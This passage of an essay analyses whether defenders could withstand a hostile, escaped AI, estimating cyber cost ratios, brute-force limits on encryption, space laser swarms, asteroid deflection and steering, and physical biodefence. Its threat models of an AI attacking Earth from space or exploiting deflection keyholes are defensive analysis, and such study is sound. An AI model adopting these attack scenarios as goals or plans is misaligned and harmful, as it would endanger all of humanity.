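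In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, expensive inference would keep defenders at the stage where they can't yet cover every way in, while cheaper inference could take them past it. CNAS says that the advantage isn't settled in advance and that policy and research can influence it. Lohn reached a similar view in a broader survey, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). He collects nine arguments for each side having the advantage and concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will favour one of them. He also mentions that cost estimates for offensive cyber operations vary by six orders of magnitude. So wide a range for the attacker's costs alone makes any single value of k for cybersecurity a guess.

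### Encryption

Encryption is the best case for defenders. It scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A 256-bit key is a string of 256 ones and zeros, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷, and an attacker who knows no better method has to try them one by one.

Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to try every key. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer which erases one bit of information must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant (not the cost-exchange ratio). At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If trying a key meant erasing just one bit, trying them all would take about 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules. The Sun will give off about 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules over its ten-billion-year life, so the attacker would need the lifetime output of nearly three trillion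 Suns. With a computer as cold as empty space, at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the attacker would still need about 25 billion. A real computer erases far more than one bit per key, so the true figures would be much higher.

The defender, meanwhile, needs very little computing. AES, the most widely used cipher of this kind, encrypts each block of data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and in 14 with a 256-bit key. Using the longer key takes the defender about 40% more computing and gives the attacker about 3 × 10³⁸ times as many keys to try. Even an attacker who had mobilised the whole solar system could not find the key by brute force, and defenders would not need to occupy any of it to prevent this.

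Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which can run every step backwards and so never has to erase anything, could in principle search the keys using much less energy. But it would still have to try them, and even if every atom of the Earth were a computer that tried 10¹⁵ keys a second, getting through them all would take almost 30,000 years.

Quantum computers weaken the argument in a different way. Grover's algorithm could find the key in about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶. If each step used only Landauer's minimum for one bit, the total energy would be less than the world now consumes in a day, so the comparison with the Sun no longer applies. The obstacle becomes time, because the steps have to follow one another and would take about 10²² years at a billion a second. Extra machines help little, since a hundred of them finish only ten times sooner than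 one. To finish within a century, the attacker would need about 10⁴⁰ machines.

Quantum computers are a much greater danger to the older methods that two strangers use to agree on a key over the internet. Shor's algorithm, another quantum method, would break those methods quickly on a large enough machine, and engineers have begun to replace them with methods that should resist it. Nobody has proved that the replacements are safe, or that AES has no hidden weakness. All the calculations above assume that the attacker has to search for the key, which would not be true of a superintelligence that discovered a mathematical shortcut.

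An attacker probably wouldn't need to break the encryption, because attackers usually go round it. They can steal the key, bribe someone who has it, or break into the computer where the owner reads the decoded message. The effort of breaking in depends on how well people have protected that computer, so all the uncertainties about software apply here too. Encryption also can't stop a physical attack, such as a missile strike. Strong encryption makes a defence much safer only if the defenders can also protect the people and machines that hold the keys.

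## Could a defence confined to Earth survive an attacker in space?

The attacker in *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* uses either a giant laser or an asteroid. We can use known physics to roughly estimate how large each weapon would have to be and how much warning people would have.

### How large a laser?

The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Doubling this with a laser would take nearly 9,000 times the power humanity now uses, but less than a billionth of the Sun's output. A planet's temperature, measured from absolute zero, rises with the fourth root of the energy it absorbs, so doubling that energy would raise the Earth's average surface temperature from about 15°C to 70°C. The warmer air would then hold more water vapour, which traps heat, so the temperature would rise further.

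At the Earth's distance from the Sun, each square metre of solar collector receives 1,361 watts. If the attacker turned a fifth of that into laser light, it would need about 640 million square kilometres of collectors, more than the surface of the Earth. At ten grams per square metre, about the weight of a very thin plastic film, they would weigh 6.4 billion tonnes, only as much as a rocky asteroid 1.7 kilometres across. An attacker that began with one tonne of machinery would have to double it 33 times to reach that mass. That would take 33 years if it doubled every year, the fastest rate Binder calculated for machines like today's, and under three years if it doubled every month.

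Aiming the light is easier than collecting it. Even a perfect laser beam spreads out as it travels, an effect called diffraction. The width of the spot it makes is

d = 2.44 λL/D,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, L is the distance to the target and D is the width of the mirror that sends out the beam. Suppose the wavelength is a millionth of a metre and the laser is one astronomical unit away, which is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, or 150 million kilometres. A mirror only three centimetres wide would then keep the spot no wider than the Earth.

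No mirror that small could handle so much power, but the attacker could divide it among 170 million one-gigawatt lasers, all pointed at the Earth. Plain mirrors that reflected sunlight would not work from so far away. The Sun appears as a disc rather than a point, so its reflected light also spreads, and from more than about 1.4 million kilometres some of it would miss the Earth.

Lasers with this combined power would kill slowly if they lit the whole planet. At first they would warm the top 70 metres of the oceans by about one degree every ten days. Land would heat faster, but defenders would still have days or weeks to respond. The attacker could shorten that time by concentrating the beams. With mirrors 37 centimetres wide, the same lasers could focus all their light on a spot 1,000 kilometres across, roughly the size of France, where it would be 160 times as strong as sunlight. The attacker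 could burn the regions with launch sites first, then heat the rest of the planet.

### Shooting at the laser

The cheap projectile that Barten's commenter had in mind would take about 87 days to cross one astronomical unit at 20 kilometres per second. The attacker could see the launch eight minutes later and would have nearly three months to react. If the attacker's industry doubled every year, that industry would be only 18% larger when the projectile arrived. With monthly doubling it would be seven times as large, and with weekly doubling more than 5,000 times as large.

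The attacker could also shoot at incoming projectiles. If 1,700 of its gigawatt lasers, a hundred-thousandth of the total, each had a ten-metre mirror, together they could boil away a one-tonne iron projectile a million kilometres away in under ten minutes. This assumes the projectile absorbs the light and has one square metre facing the lasers. The projectile would need 14 hours to cover the remaining distance, so defenders would have to send a great many at once, or hide them.

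The commenter was picturing a single object, perhaps a wide, thin one that focused the beam. A swarm of separate lasers and collectors has no such weak point, so defenders would have to destroy it piece by piece. The mass they would have to launch for each tonne destroyed depends mainly on the size of the pieces. A collector of one square kilometre would weigh ten tonnes. If a guided projectile of ten kilograms could wreck it, and sending each kilogram from Earth took 300 kilograms of rocket and fuel, defenders would use three tonnes to destroy ten, so the cost-exchange ratio k would be 0.3. If the attacker made its collectors a hundredth of that size, each would weigh 100 kilograms, and k would be 30.

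Even with the larger collectors, wrecking the whole swarm would take 6.4 million tonnes of projectiles, or 64,000 rocket launches of 100 tonnes each. Defenders who could do that would already have a large space industry, so they would hardly be confined to Earth.

Lasers would probably serve the defenders better than projectiles. A thousand one-gigawatt lasers would need about a twentieth of the power humanity now uses, not counting losses. Mirrors 100 metres wide could focus their light on a patch 3.7 kilometres across at a distance of one astronomical unit, lighting it about 60 times as brightly as the Sun does. A thin dark film there would heat to around 650°C in well under a second. If the defenders destroyed one such patch every second, they could destroy the finished swarm in about two years.

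The defenders would do better to start earlier, while the swarm was small enough that they could burn it faster than it grew. If it doubled every month, they would have to start before it reached about 6% of its final size. If it doubled every year, they could wait until it was about three quarters complete. These figures are optimistic, because the lasers would have to pass through the Earth's atmosphere and the attacker could make its collectors reflect the light. Even at 6% of its final size, the swarm would have about 10,000 times the defenders' laser power. The fragility objection is therefore right that a small force can destroy large, thin structures, but only if that force fires before the attacker does.

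Defenders would at least know where to aim, because the swarm's heat would reveal its position. Collectors that turned a fifth of the sunlight they absorbed into laser light would give off the rest as heat, and the finished swarm would radiate nearly six times as much as the Earth does. An attacker could try to direct that heat away from the defenders, but it would be hard to hide so much of it from every telescope during years of building.

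The defenders could also block the beam with a reflecting film as wide as the Earth. If the film were as thin as the attacker's collectors, it would need only a fifth of their mass, because the collectors convert sunlight inefficiently and the film would not have to convert it at all. That makes k about 0.2. The material could come from an asteroid about one kilometre across. However, the film would be as fragile as the collectors, and something would have to hold it in place against the pressure of the light. This defence would require an industry in space near the Earth, which is much less than a colonised solar system but more than Barten expects the defenders' controllers to allow.

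### What military writers think

Military writers have long debated whether attack or defence has the advantage in space, usually with satellites in mind, and most favour attack. Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, sets out the usual reasons before disagreeing with the conclusion. Satellites follow predictable orbits and have no terrain to hide behind. Every kilogram of protection leaves less weight for the equipment a satellite needs for its mission, and a weapon built only to destroy a satellite will nearly always be cheaper than the satellite. Townsend quotes two former Pentagon officials, James Finch and Shawn Steen, who consider threatening targets in space "far easier and cheaper than defending them".

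*Offensive Dominance in Space*, by the Space Force officer Brian Goodman, compares the cost of satellites with the cost of attacking them. In 2008 the United States destroyed one of its own satellites, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, with a missile shot that cost $40 million to $60 million. Goodman calls one to four a conservative estimate of the ratio of attack cost to satellite cost. He also compares the 24 satellites that GPS navigation needs, which would cost about $11.9 billion to replace with the latest model, with a $420 radio that can jam their signals at close range. These ratios differ from k, which compares the cost of the weapon with the cost of protecting its target. They also come from attacks that nobody tried to stop, so they show that an undefended satellite is cheap to attack.

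In *In Defense of Space Offense*, Kleitz (2025) argues more generally that the side that seizes the initiative in space has the advantage, because space offers little of the nearby supplies, concealment and fortifications that help defenders on Earth. Kleitz concludes that defenders should counterattack at once instead of trying to withstand the attack. A writer in Small Wars Journal also recommends offence for controlling a group of orbits, and counts being first to occupy unclaimed orbits as offence.

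If these writers are right, their argument supports the commenter more than Barten. Barten's attacker has most of its equipment in space, where it is easy to see and hard to protect. The defenders can dig into hundreds of metres of rock and use the oceans to absorb heat. If attacking in space is easier than defending there, the defenders would benefit only if their controllers allowed them to strike first, perhaps at machines that had not yet harmed anyone.

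Townsend disagrees, though he accepts that attack has a strong advantage against a single satellite. He argues that a country needs the information satellites collect and transmit, and that it can move a signal to another satellite within moments. He therefore considers the balance roughly neutral for a constellation, and slightly in favour of defence for a country's overall access to space. The same reasoning applies to the attacker's swarm, since losing a few thousand of its 170 million lasers would hardly matter.

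Townsend makes an exception for weapons in space that can strike the ground, the kind Barten describes. No country had deployed any when Townsend wrote. He expects that each weapon would be vulnerable, and that they would be extremely dangerous because each side would be tempted to use its own before losing them.

The Space Review's *The future of war in space is defensive* takes the opposite view, drawing on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who held that defence is the stronger form of war. It argues that well-prepared defenders can wait for an attack in a position of their choosing, such as high in a planet's gravity well, where a spacecraft has an advantage over anything below it, and then strike back. But the article admits that the United States has not made the necessary preparations, and defenders on the Earth's surface would be at the bottom of the well. A projectile must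 reach 11.2 kilometres per second to escape from Earth, but only about six metres per second to escape from a ten-kilometre asteroid.

### Building further out

Barten answered the commenter by moving the attacker further out. Neptune is about 30 astronomical units from the Sun, and that distance would protect an attacker there. A projectile from Earth travelling at 20 kilometres per second would take seven years to arrive. Light takes more than four hours each way, so defenders firing a laser would be aiming at where the target was over four hours earlier, and the beam would take just as long to arrive. Over that combined delay of more than eight hours, a machine that could accelerate at a thousandth of Earth's gravity could move about 4,500 kilometres in any direction. At one astronomical unit from Earth, the delay would be short enough that it could move only five kilometres.

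The Earth can't dodge, and the attacker could still hit it with a beam from Neptune using mirrors less than a metre wide. Distance weakens the beam only when the attacker needs to focus it on a small area. To burn a ten-kilometre-wide launch site from Neptune, the attacker would need mirrors about 1.1 kilometres wide, compared with 37 metres from one astronomical unit away.

Power is a greater problem for the attacker. Sunlight is 900 times weaker at Neptune than at Earth, so the attacker would need 900 times as much collector area, over a thousand times the surface of the Earth. The collector film would weigh about as much as four ten-kilometre asteroids, which is within reach of a large space industry but adds ten doublings to the building time. Fusion would avoid this if the attacker could build suitable reactors, but they would need at least half a tonne of deuterium, a heavy form of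 hydrogen, every second.

The attacker also has to get there. The space probe Voyager 2 took 12 years to reach Neptune. A faster ship would need less time, but even one travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take over 40 years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. A beam sent from there would take another four years to reach Earth, and the mirrors would have to be more than seven kilometres wide to keep the beam no wider than the planet.

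Barten's reply therefore holds for defenders who stay on Earth permanently, but others would have years or decades to change their minds about staying. Whether they would use that time depends on whether they know that the attacker has escaped and where it has gone. A ship of a few tonnes leaving Earth could be much harder to notice than a growing swarm.

### War between galaxies

In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge published an essay about a much larger contest, between two civilisations that each control a galaxy. Rob Wiblin retold it in a video for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Both think a prepared defender would have a strong advantage.

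The imaginary war is between our galaxy and Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. Both sides have every technology that known physics allows. The attacker could combine the light of its stars into a laser of 10³⁵ watts and fire it without warning. Wiblin says this would destroy the Earth within a few microseconds, though his own figures imply about a millisecond.

But attackers in Andromeda would see our galaxy as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam would take just as long to arrive. They could predict where a star or planet would be, but not a habitat that had changed course at random for five million years. They could also fire projectiles that steer towards moving targets, but even at 90% of the speed of light, these would arrive over a quarter of a million years after the light from their launch. A small sideways push would then make the projectiles miss, and would take far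 less energy than launching them.

Invading ships would do worst. They would have to carry fuel to slow down, and their exhaust would point at the defenders for thousands of years as they braked. On arrival they would face the industry of a whole galaxy, with their own supplies millions of light years behind them.

The defenders get these advantages only if they move most of their industry away from stars and planets and spread it among billions of moving habitats, with sensors throughout the galaxy and hidden weapons for striking back. The two sides are also evenly matched, whereas a much richer attacker might be able to send more projectiles than the defenders could track.

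Barten's defenders meet none of these conditions. They live on one planet, whose orbit anybody can predict, and their opponent may have far more energy. The delay is minutes or hours instead of millions of years. An attacker that only wants to kill everyone doesn't have to brake or hold territory. Millidge himself expects the balance to be much closer in a war between neighbouring solar systems, and Wiblin warns that a species on a single planet is as vulnerable as it could be.

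However, the attacker might eventually meet the conditions. An AI that had spread its machines around the outer solar system would be very hard for defenders on Earth to find and destroy. Wiblin expects that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. If something similar is true of the solar system, a strong advantage for defence in space would hurt people who stayed on Earth, because it would protect whoever got there before them. It would also make settling early more valuable, which supports Barten's conclusion, though not his claim that offence wins.

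### Pushing an asteroid away

An attacker using an asteroid would need no laser or collectors, and gravity would supply most of the energy. Lubin and Cohen consider an asteroid in *Don't Forget To Look Up* (2022) that is ten kilometres wide, weighs 1.36 × 10¹⁵ kilograms and approaches at 20 kilometres per second. It would hit with about 10,000 times the energy of all the world's nuclear weapons, in an impact roughly similar to the one that killed the dinosaurs.

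People have already moved a much smaller asteroid. In September 2022 NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. According to *Ejecta fate and deposition in the Didymos-Dimorphos system after the DART impact* (2026), the spacecraft struck at 6.14 kilometres per second and shortened Dimorphos's orbital period by about 33 minutes.

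Debris flying backwards from the crater gave Dimorphos an extra push. *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos* (2023) measures this with a factor β, which compares the momentum the asteroid gained with the momentum the spacecraft brought. For a head-on push,

β = MΔv/(mU),

where M and m are the masses of the asteroid and the spacecraft, Δv is the asteroid's change of speed and U is the speed of impact. If β is 1, the debris added nothing. *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025) could say only that β was between 2.2 and 4.9, depending on how dense Dimorphos is. Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, avoided assuming a density by reconstructing the debris from pictures, and estimated β at 2.13, give or take 0.19. The European spacecraft Hera can test their result.

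DART weighed about 580 kilograms when it hit Dimorphos. With a β of 2.13, the impact transferred about 7.6 million kilogram-metres per second of momentum. The same impact would change the speed of Lubin and Cohen's asteroid by less than six billionths of a metre per second.

The speed change needed to make an asteroid miss the Earth depends on how much warning defenders have. Lubin and Cohen calculate that one metre per second is enough 75 days before impact, because it moves the asteroid by about the Earth's radius in that time. With half the time, the speed change has to be twice as large. With many years of warning, defenders can push the asteroid along its orbit, which changes how long each orbit takes. The shift in its arrival time grows with every orbit, and the asteroid ends up displaced by about three times the speed change multiplied by the time. The table applies this factor of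 three only to the two longest warnings.

| Time before impact | Change of speed needed | Equivalent DART impacts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.5 metres per second | 450 million |
| 75 days | 1 metre per second | 180 million |
| 1 year | 21 centimetres per second | 37 million |
| 10 years | 7 millimetres per second | 1.2 million |
| 100 years | 0.7 millimetres per second | 120,000 |

These figures are probably too low, because β would be smaller for a ten-kilometre asteroid. Song and colleagues found that debris faster than one metre per second supplied 71% of the extra push in a representative reconstruction. Slower debris supplied the rest, but it could not escape from an asteroid that large.

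Nuclear weapons would do far better than copies of DART. Lubin and Cohen propose to break the asteroid into pieces and spread them so widely that nearly all miss Earth. Explosions one month before impact would have to total about 330 megatons, a twentieth of the world's arsenal by the paper's figures. The bombs would weigh 83 tonnes, which a few large rockets might carry. Lubin and Cohen think six months' warning could be enough, even with existing technology. But the bombs would have to explode deep inside the asteroid, and existing thermonuclear bombs could not survive hitting it at full speed, so earlier projectiles would have to dig a hole for them, which nobody has tried.

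### Why it is easier to miss than to hit

An attacker would seldom find a ten-kilometre asteroid already on course to hit the Earth. Suppose it chooses one that would pass ten million kilometres away in ten years. The attacker would have to change the asteroid's speed by about 11 metres per second to make it hit. Defenders who acted soon afterwards would have to change its speed by only about seven millimetres per second, some 1,500 times less. This is because they would need to move the asteroid by one Earth radius instead of ten million kilometres.

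Defenders lose this advantage if they have too little warning. In this example, they would need a stronger push than the attacker only if they acted in the last week before impact. If the asteroid would otherwise have passed one million kilometres from Earth, the attacker would need only a tenth of the push, and the defenders would lose their advantage about 70 days before impact. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) also points out that the usefulness of deflection depends on how early people detect the object and on the object's properties.

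The attacker's push would be hard to hide. The attacker could move the asteroid by digging up rock and throwing it backwards at one kilometre per second, but this would use up about 1% of the asteroid, or 14 billion tonnes of rock, and require 230 gigawatts for a year even with no losses. The essay *Colder Wars* suggests attacking instead from the Kuiper Belt, a vast region of icy bodies beyond Neptune that nobody could patrol. A body circling the Sun at 40 astronomical units would have to slow down by about 3.7 kilometres per second to fall towards the Earth, and the fall would take 46 years. Some Kuiper Belt bodies already follow long, narrow orbits and would need a much weaker push.

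All this treats the asteroid as a passive rock once the attacker has aimed it. *Colder Wars* objects that an intelligent attacker could dig lasers into the asteroid and shoot down whatever the defenders sent. Even if the lasers lost every exchange, they would succeed if they held out until impact. The attacker could also correct the asteroid's course after each push. The essay doesn't settle who would win this fight and assumes the worst. Breaking up the asteroid might be the best answer, because the scattered pieces would have no engines to correct their course, but the bombs would have to get past the lasers.

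Acting early saves far more effort when the asteroid has to pass the Earth once before it hits. On the earlier pass it must go through a small region, called a keyhole, where the Earth's gravity bends its path into a later collision. *Threat Mitigation* gives the example of asteroid 2004 VD17, whose keyhole was about 15 kilometres wide, while the Earth was effectively a target 15,000 kilometres wide. To push a ten-kilometre asteroid out of a keyhole that size, defenders with ten years before the pass would need about 1,400 DART impacts instead of 1.2 million.

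*Threat Mitigation* notes that people often have to decide whether to deflect an asteroid before they can tell whether it will hit. Governments might therefore hesitate over an expensive mission that would probably turn out to be unnecessary. A hostile AI could exploit this by waiting until just before the keyhole to make its last correction.

### The deflection dilemma

Keyholes would also help the attacker, since a small push could put a harmless asteroid into one. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned of such misuse in 1994, arguing that any technology that can push asteroids away from the Earth can also push them towards it. *From impact refugees to deterritorialized states* (2021) describes the resulting dilemma, which is that people need the technology to stop an asteroid, but somebody could use it to cause a catastrophe on purpose. Sagan and Ostro thought misuse might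 well be the greater danger, because large asteroids rarely hit the Earth naturally.

That reasoning is weaker against an attacker who can develop the technology alone. If people refused to build it, they would give up their own protection without hindering an AI that had already escaped. The dilemma remains serious when the attacker is an AI or terrorist group still on Earth, which might steal a system it could not build. A system that could barely deflect a ten-kilometre asteroid with ten years' warning would be about 1,500 times too weak to steer one into Earth if it would otherwise pass ten million kilometres away. But it could redirect one that was going to pass very close, so its owners would have to guard it most carefully before such a pass.

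To use their advantage against asteroids, defenders would need telescopes that covered the whole sky, interceptors ready to leave, and permission to use them years before anyone could be certain of an impact. They would not need to settle the solar system, but some of this equipment would probably have to be in space, because a rocket launched from Earth after the alarm might use up months of the warning time travelling to the asteroid.

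## Does the argument hold for technology nobody has invented yet?

Defenders can plan against lasers and asteroids because physics already describes both. The second version of Barten's requirement, in *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, concerns weapons that nobody can describe yet. Under it, defensive AIs must "invent and weaponize" enough science to withstand whatever an attacker could build from the remaining science. But knowledge differs so much from energy or metal that little of the earlier arithmetic applies to it.

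### How knowledge differs from resources

Defenders who occupy an asteroid deny it to the attacker, but a discovery denies the attacker nothing, because both sides can know the same thing. In the resource version of the argument, denial adds k, the cost-exchange ratio, to what each unit is worth to the defenders. For a discovery, this extra gain is zero at best, and it can be negative because the attacker may copy what the defenders find.

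Suppose a discovery is worth v to the defence and would be worth w to an attacker, and that making it raises the attacker's chance of having it by p. On average the defenders then gain

v − pw.

For an air filter, w is close to zero, so the defenders can publish the design. For a new weapon, w might be ten times v, and inventing it would then do more harm than good if p were above 10%.

Copying can also help the defenders. Once one laboratory has worked out a vaccine, factories everywhere can use the recipe, so a few researchers can protect billions of people.

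A harder problem is that nobody knows how much is left to discover. The remainder may grow as defenders work, since one invention often makes others possible, so defenders could never be sure they had done enough. If people one day discovered everything, they would automatically meet Barten's second requirement because nothing would be left to invent, but one of the weapons they had discovered might still have no defence.

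Defenders can therefore meet the requirement only if some defences work against weapons that the defences' designers never thought of. Such a defence doesn't have to be a weapon, although Barten's wording specifies one, and it may not require new science.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives reasons to doubt that such defences will always exist. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck, and people cannot uninvent a technology once they have it.

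Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and no authority can reliably solve global problems. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as destruction at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, which is far short of extinction. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

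The best-known example in Nick Bostrom's paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is an imagined world where anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Real bombs need materials that are very hard to produce, but the physicist Leo Szilard couldn't have known that when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Experts can be wrong even about a bomb they designed. In 1954, American scientists expected a test to release between four and eight megatons, but it released 15 because an ingredient they had assumed would contribute nothing added to the explosion.

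A long run of harmless inventions is limited evidence that future ones will be harmless too. Suppose each invention independently had a 3 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. A thousand harmless inventions in a row would still happen about 5% of the time, so such a record can't quite rule out that rate. At the same rate, the next thousand inventions would have about a 95% chance of including at least one harmful one. Real inventions aren't random draws, and people often have some idea of what they are about to find, but a superintelligent attacker would use such clues to look for harmful inventions.

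Bostrom supports developing protective technology before the dangerous kind, which he calls differential technological development. He accepts that this offers no lasting solution if protective technology is much harder to develop than the destructive kind. In that case, no amount of research would meet Barten's requirement, and somebody would have to stop attackers from using what they knew. Bostrom therefore considers far stronger policing and global governance. At the extreme, everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI would watch the recordings for suspicious behaviour.

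Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, objects to this remedy in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argues that universal surveillance needs one dominant power to run it, which a multipolar world lacks. A powerful AI could also take over the system and turn it on the people it was meant to protect. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". He objects to Bostrom's solution more than to his hypothesis, though good enough defences would make the hypothesis false as well.

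Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that armour is better where it is an option, but says it often isn't. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't make everyone impossible to kill. He would decide case by case, and thinks armour against disease may be cheap enough.

### Why budgets are the wrong test in biology

Barten and Martin rate biology as strongly offence-dominant and expect AI to help attackers create new pathogens quickly. Attackers already have an advantage because a contagious pathogen copies itself, so they only need to cause the first infections.

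Bostrom illustrates the difference with two imaginary technologies that take the same resources to use, namely five semi-skilled people working for a year. If the result is one small nuclear bomb, he thinks most cities might survive. If it is a pathogen that can kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years.

Suppose the second group spends $1 million and the defence costs $1 billion. Then k is 1,000, and the break-even formula gives the absurd result that defenders need 99.9% of all resources, when they need only $1 billion. If the attackers had ten times the money, they might release more pathogens in more places, but people wouldn't need ten times as many masks. The cost of this kind of defence depends mainly on how many people need protecting, so a high k hardly matters as long as the defence works. If the equipment can't stop a pathogen,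 though, buying more of it wouldn't help.

### What every pathogen has to do

A defence that relied on a list of known threats would fail Barten's requirement, since an attacker could choose a threat that wasn't on the list. *The four pillars*, an essay on biodefence that draws on research by Damon Binder and Adin Richards, argues that listing pathogens and preparing a medicine for each is a good plan against nature but "ultimately doomed" against a determined adversary. Its alternative starts from the fact that every pathogen, including those nobody has made, has to get into a person's body before it can harm them.

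Air is the hardest route of infection to block. Lungs have a large surface area and people can't stop breathing for long, but they can sterilise water, food and the objects they touch. Ordinary alcohol, for example, kills all but one in a thousand to one in ten million of the bacteria it touches, depending on the species. Wealthy countries have largely eliminated water-borne epidemics but still have respiratory pandemics.

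Respirators already block most of what comes through the air. The table gives the estimates from *The four pillars*. A protection factor of 100 means one particle in 100 gets through.

| Equipment | Protection factor | Price | Cost per person per day over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Below 10 | $0.05–0.10 | $0.05–0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–1 | $0.25–0.50 |
| Reusable rubber half-mask | 100–1,000 or more | $20–80 | $0.10–0.50 |
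| Powered respirator | About 10,000 | $600–2,500 | $5–15 |
| Sealed suit with its own air supply | About 1 million | $2,000–10,000 | $50–100 |

The essay favours the reusable half-mask. If two people both wear masks that filter the air they breathe in and out, the protection factors multiply, and only one particle in 10,000 passes between them. By the essay's estimate, a person with measles in a typical workplace infects at most one other person every four minutes on average. Cutting that rate 10,000-fold gives one infection in about 80 eight-hour shifts. Some future disease may spread more easily than measles, but the amount of fluid people breathe out sets an upper limit. This limit comes from the human body and holds for pathogens nobody has identified, so it is the sort of guarantee Barten's requirement calls for.

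Masks only work when people wear them, so *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* prefers equipment that needs little attention once installed, such as air filters and germicidal lamps, which could end an outbreak before anybody noticed it. The most promising lamps use far-UVC, ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 200 to 230 nanometres. According to SecureBio's *Physical Defenses*, far-UVC rapidly inactivates bacteria and viruses in the air and on surfaces without significant risk to people in the room. However, SecureBio advocates the technology, and *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* says that long-term safety data are lacking and that the lamps cost too much for large-scale use.

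*Air safety* also estimates that installing ventilation, filters and germicidal lamps on a mass scale would reduce the spread of a measles-like disease by 68%. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so each would still infect four to six. Buterin is more hopeful. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate testing by a factor of 3 and a general boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, which would stop even measles. But a 68% reduction is only a factor of about 3, which lowers the combined factor to 14, and that might not be enough. In either case, a disease designed to spread better than measles would still spread unless people also wore masks.

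In RAND's *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) judge that physical defences are plausible against three near-worst cases: a disease that spreads fast, one that spreads silently, and one that persists in the environment. For the fast-spreading disease, they recommend half-masks for all vital workers and air cleaning in vital workplaces equivalent to 2.5 complete air changes an hour. In a well-mixed room that already gets one air change an hour, adding that much would cut the concentration of an airborne germ by about 70%.

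Masks and filters mostly give defenders time to develop medicine. *The four pillars* suggests that medicine might have a general advantage too. Anything that replicates needs complicated machinery, which a much simpler molecule should be able to jam, as antibiotics do. Factories can mass-produce the molecule. An attacker could use similar molecules as poisons, but poisons don't copy themselves, so the harm would stay limited. If this is right, it applies to every replicating weapon, including those nobody has invented yet. The essay calls this a hunch, and defenders would still have to find a molecule that doesn't harm the patient and deliver it in time.

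### Where these defences run out

The United States doesn't yet have the masks. *The four pillars* calls for 30 million for American workers who can't stay at home, and the government bought about 2.7 million in 2023 and 2024. The essay proposes spending less than $500 million on the 30 million masks. That works out at under $17 each, below current prices, although some overseas manufacturers claim to make them for less than $5. The essay also proposes that critical workers have masks within 24 hours of an alarm, but one commenter doubted that the emergency services could distribute them so quickly in a crisis that hit every region at once.

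People must also believe the alarm. The essay proposes sequencing the genetic material in samples such as sewage to find any new pathogen before it has infected 0.1% of the population. If infections double every three days, half the population would have the disease about 27 days later. According to the essay, people will wear masks properly when infection means certain death. But if the disease is silent, they would have to do so because of something found in sewage, before it had made anybody ill. Patel and colleagues deliberately assume that officials act quickly and the public widely complies, to test the equipment separately from human behaviour. Their result therefore shows what the equipment could do in a society more disciplined than most were during the Covid pandemic.

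Protecting human bodies doesn't protect crops or ecosystems. *The four pillars* sets them aside in a footnote, on the grounds that threats to people make up the vast majority of catastrophic risk. That may be true of human attackers, but an AI that didn't depend on farming would lose nothing by attacking it.

Mirror life combines several of these problems. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, would consist of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and immune systems might not recognise them. In the worst case, a single organism could kill people, animals and plants, persist in soil and dust, and spread around the world within months. Masks would protect much less well, because the bacteria would come from the ground instead of from other people in masks, and the combined factor of 10,000 would fall to 100. For a pathogen that persists like this, Patel and colleagues turn to fully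 sealed suits and shelters with filtered air, and say that the designs still need prototypes and tests. At the prices in the table, suits for 30 million workers would cost between $270 billion and $540 billion for six months. Few countries besides the United States could pay that. Finland and Switzerland have shelters for all their citizens, who make up about 0.2% of the world's population.

Physical defences therefore seem strong against diseases that pass from person to person, but so far seem weak against anything that lives in the environment. Even a perfect biological defence would close only one domain, and by the single domain theorem an attacker needs only one open domain.

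### Inventing the defences first

Buterin's general programme for making the world easier to defend is called d/acc, which he expands in *d/acc* (2025) as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". People would speed up technologies that are more useful for protecting than for destroying, and would choose ones that don't give a central authority more power. He wants these technologies to keep people safe whether or not "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". For example, he imagines a pandemic in 2042 that dies out mostly because of air filters, although only 60% of people follow the advice.

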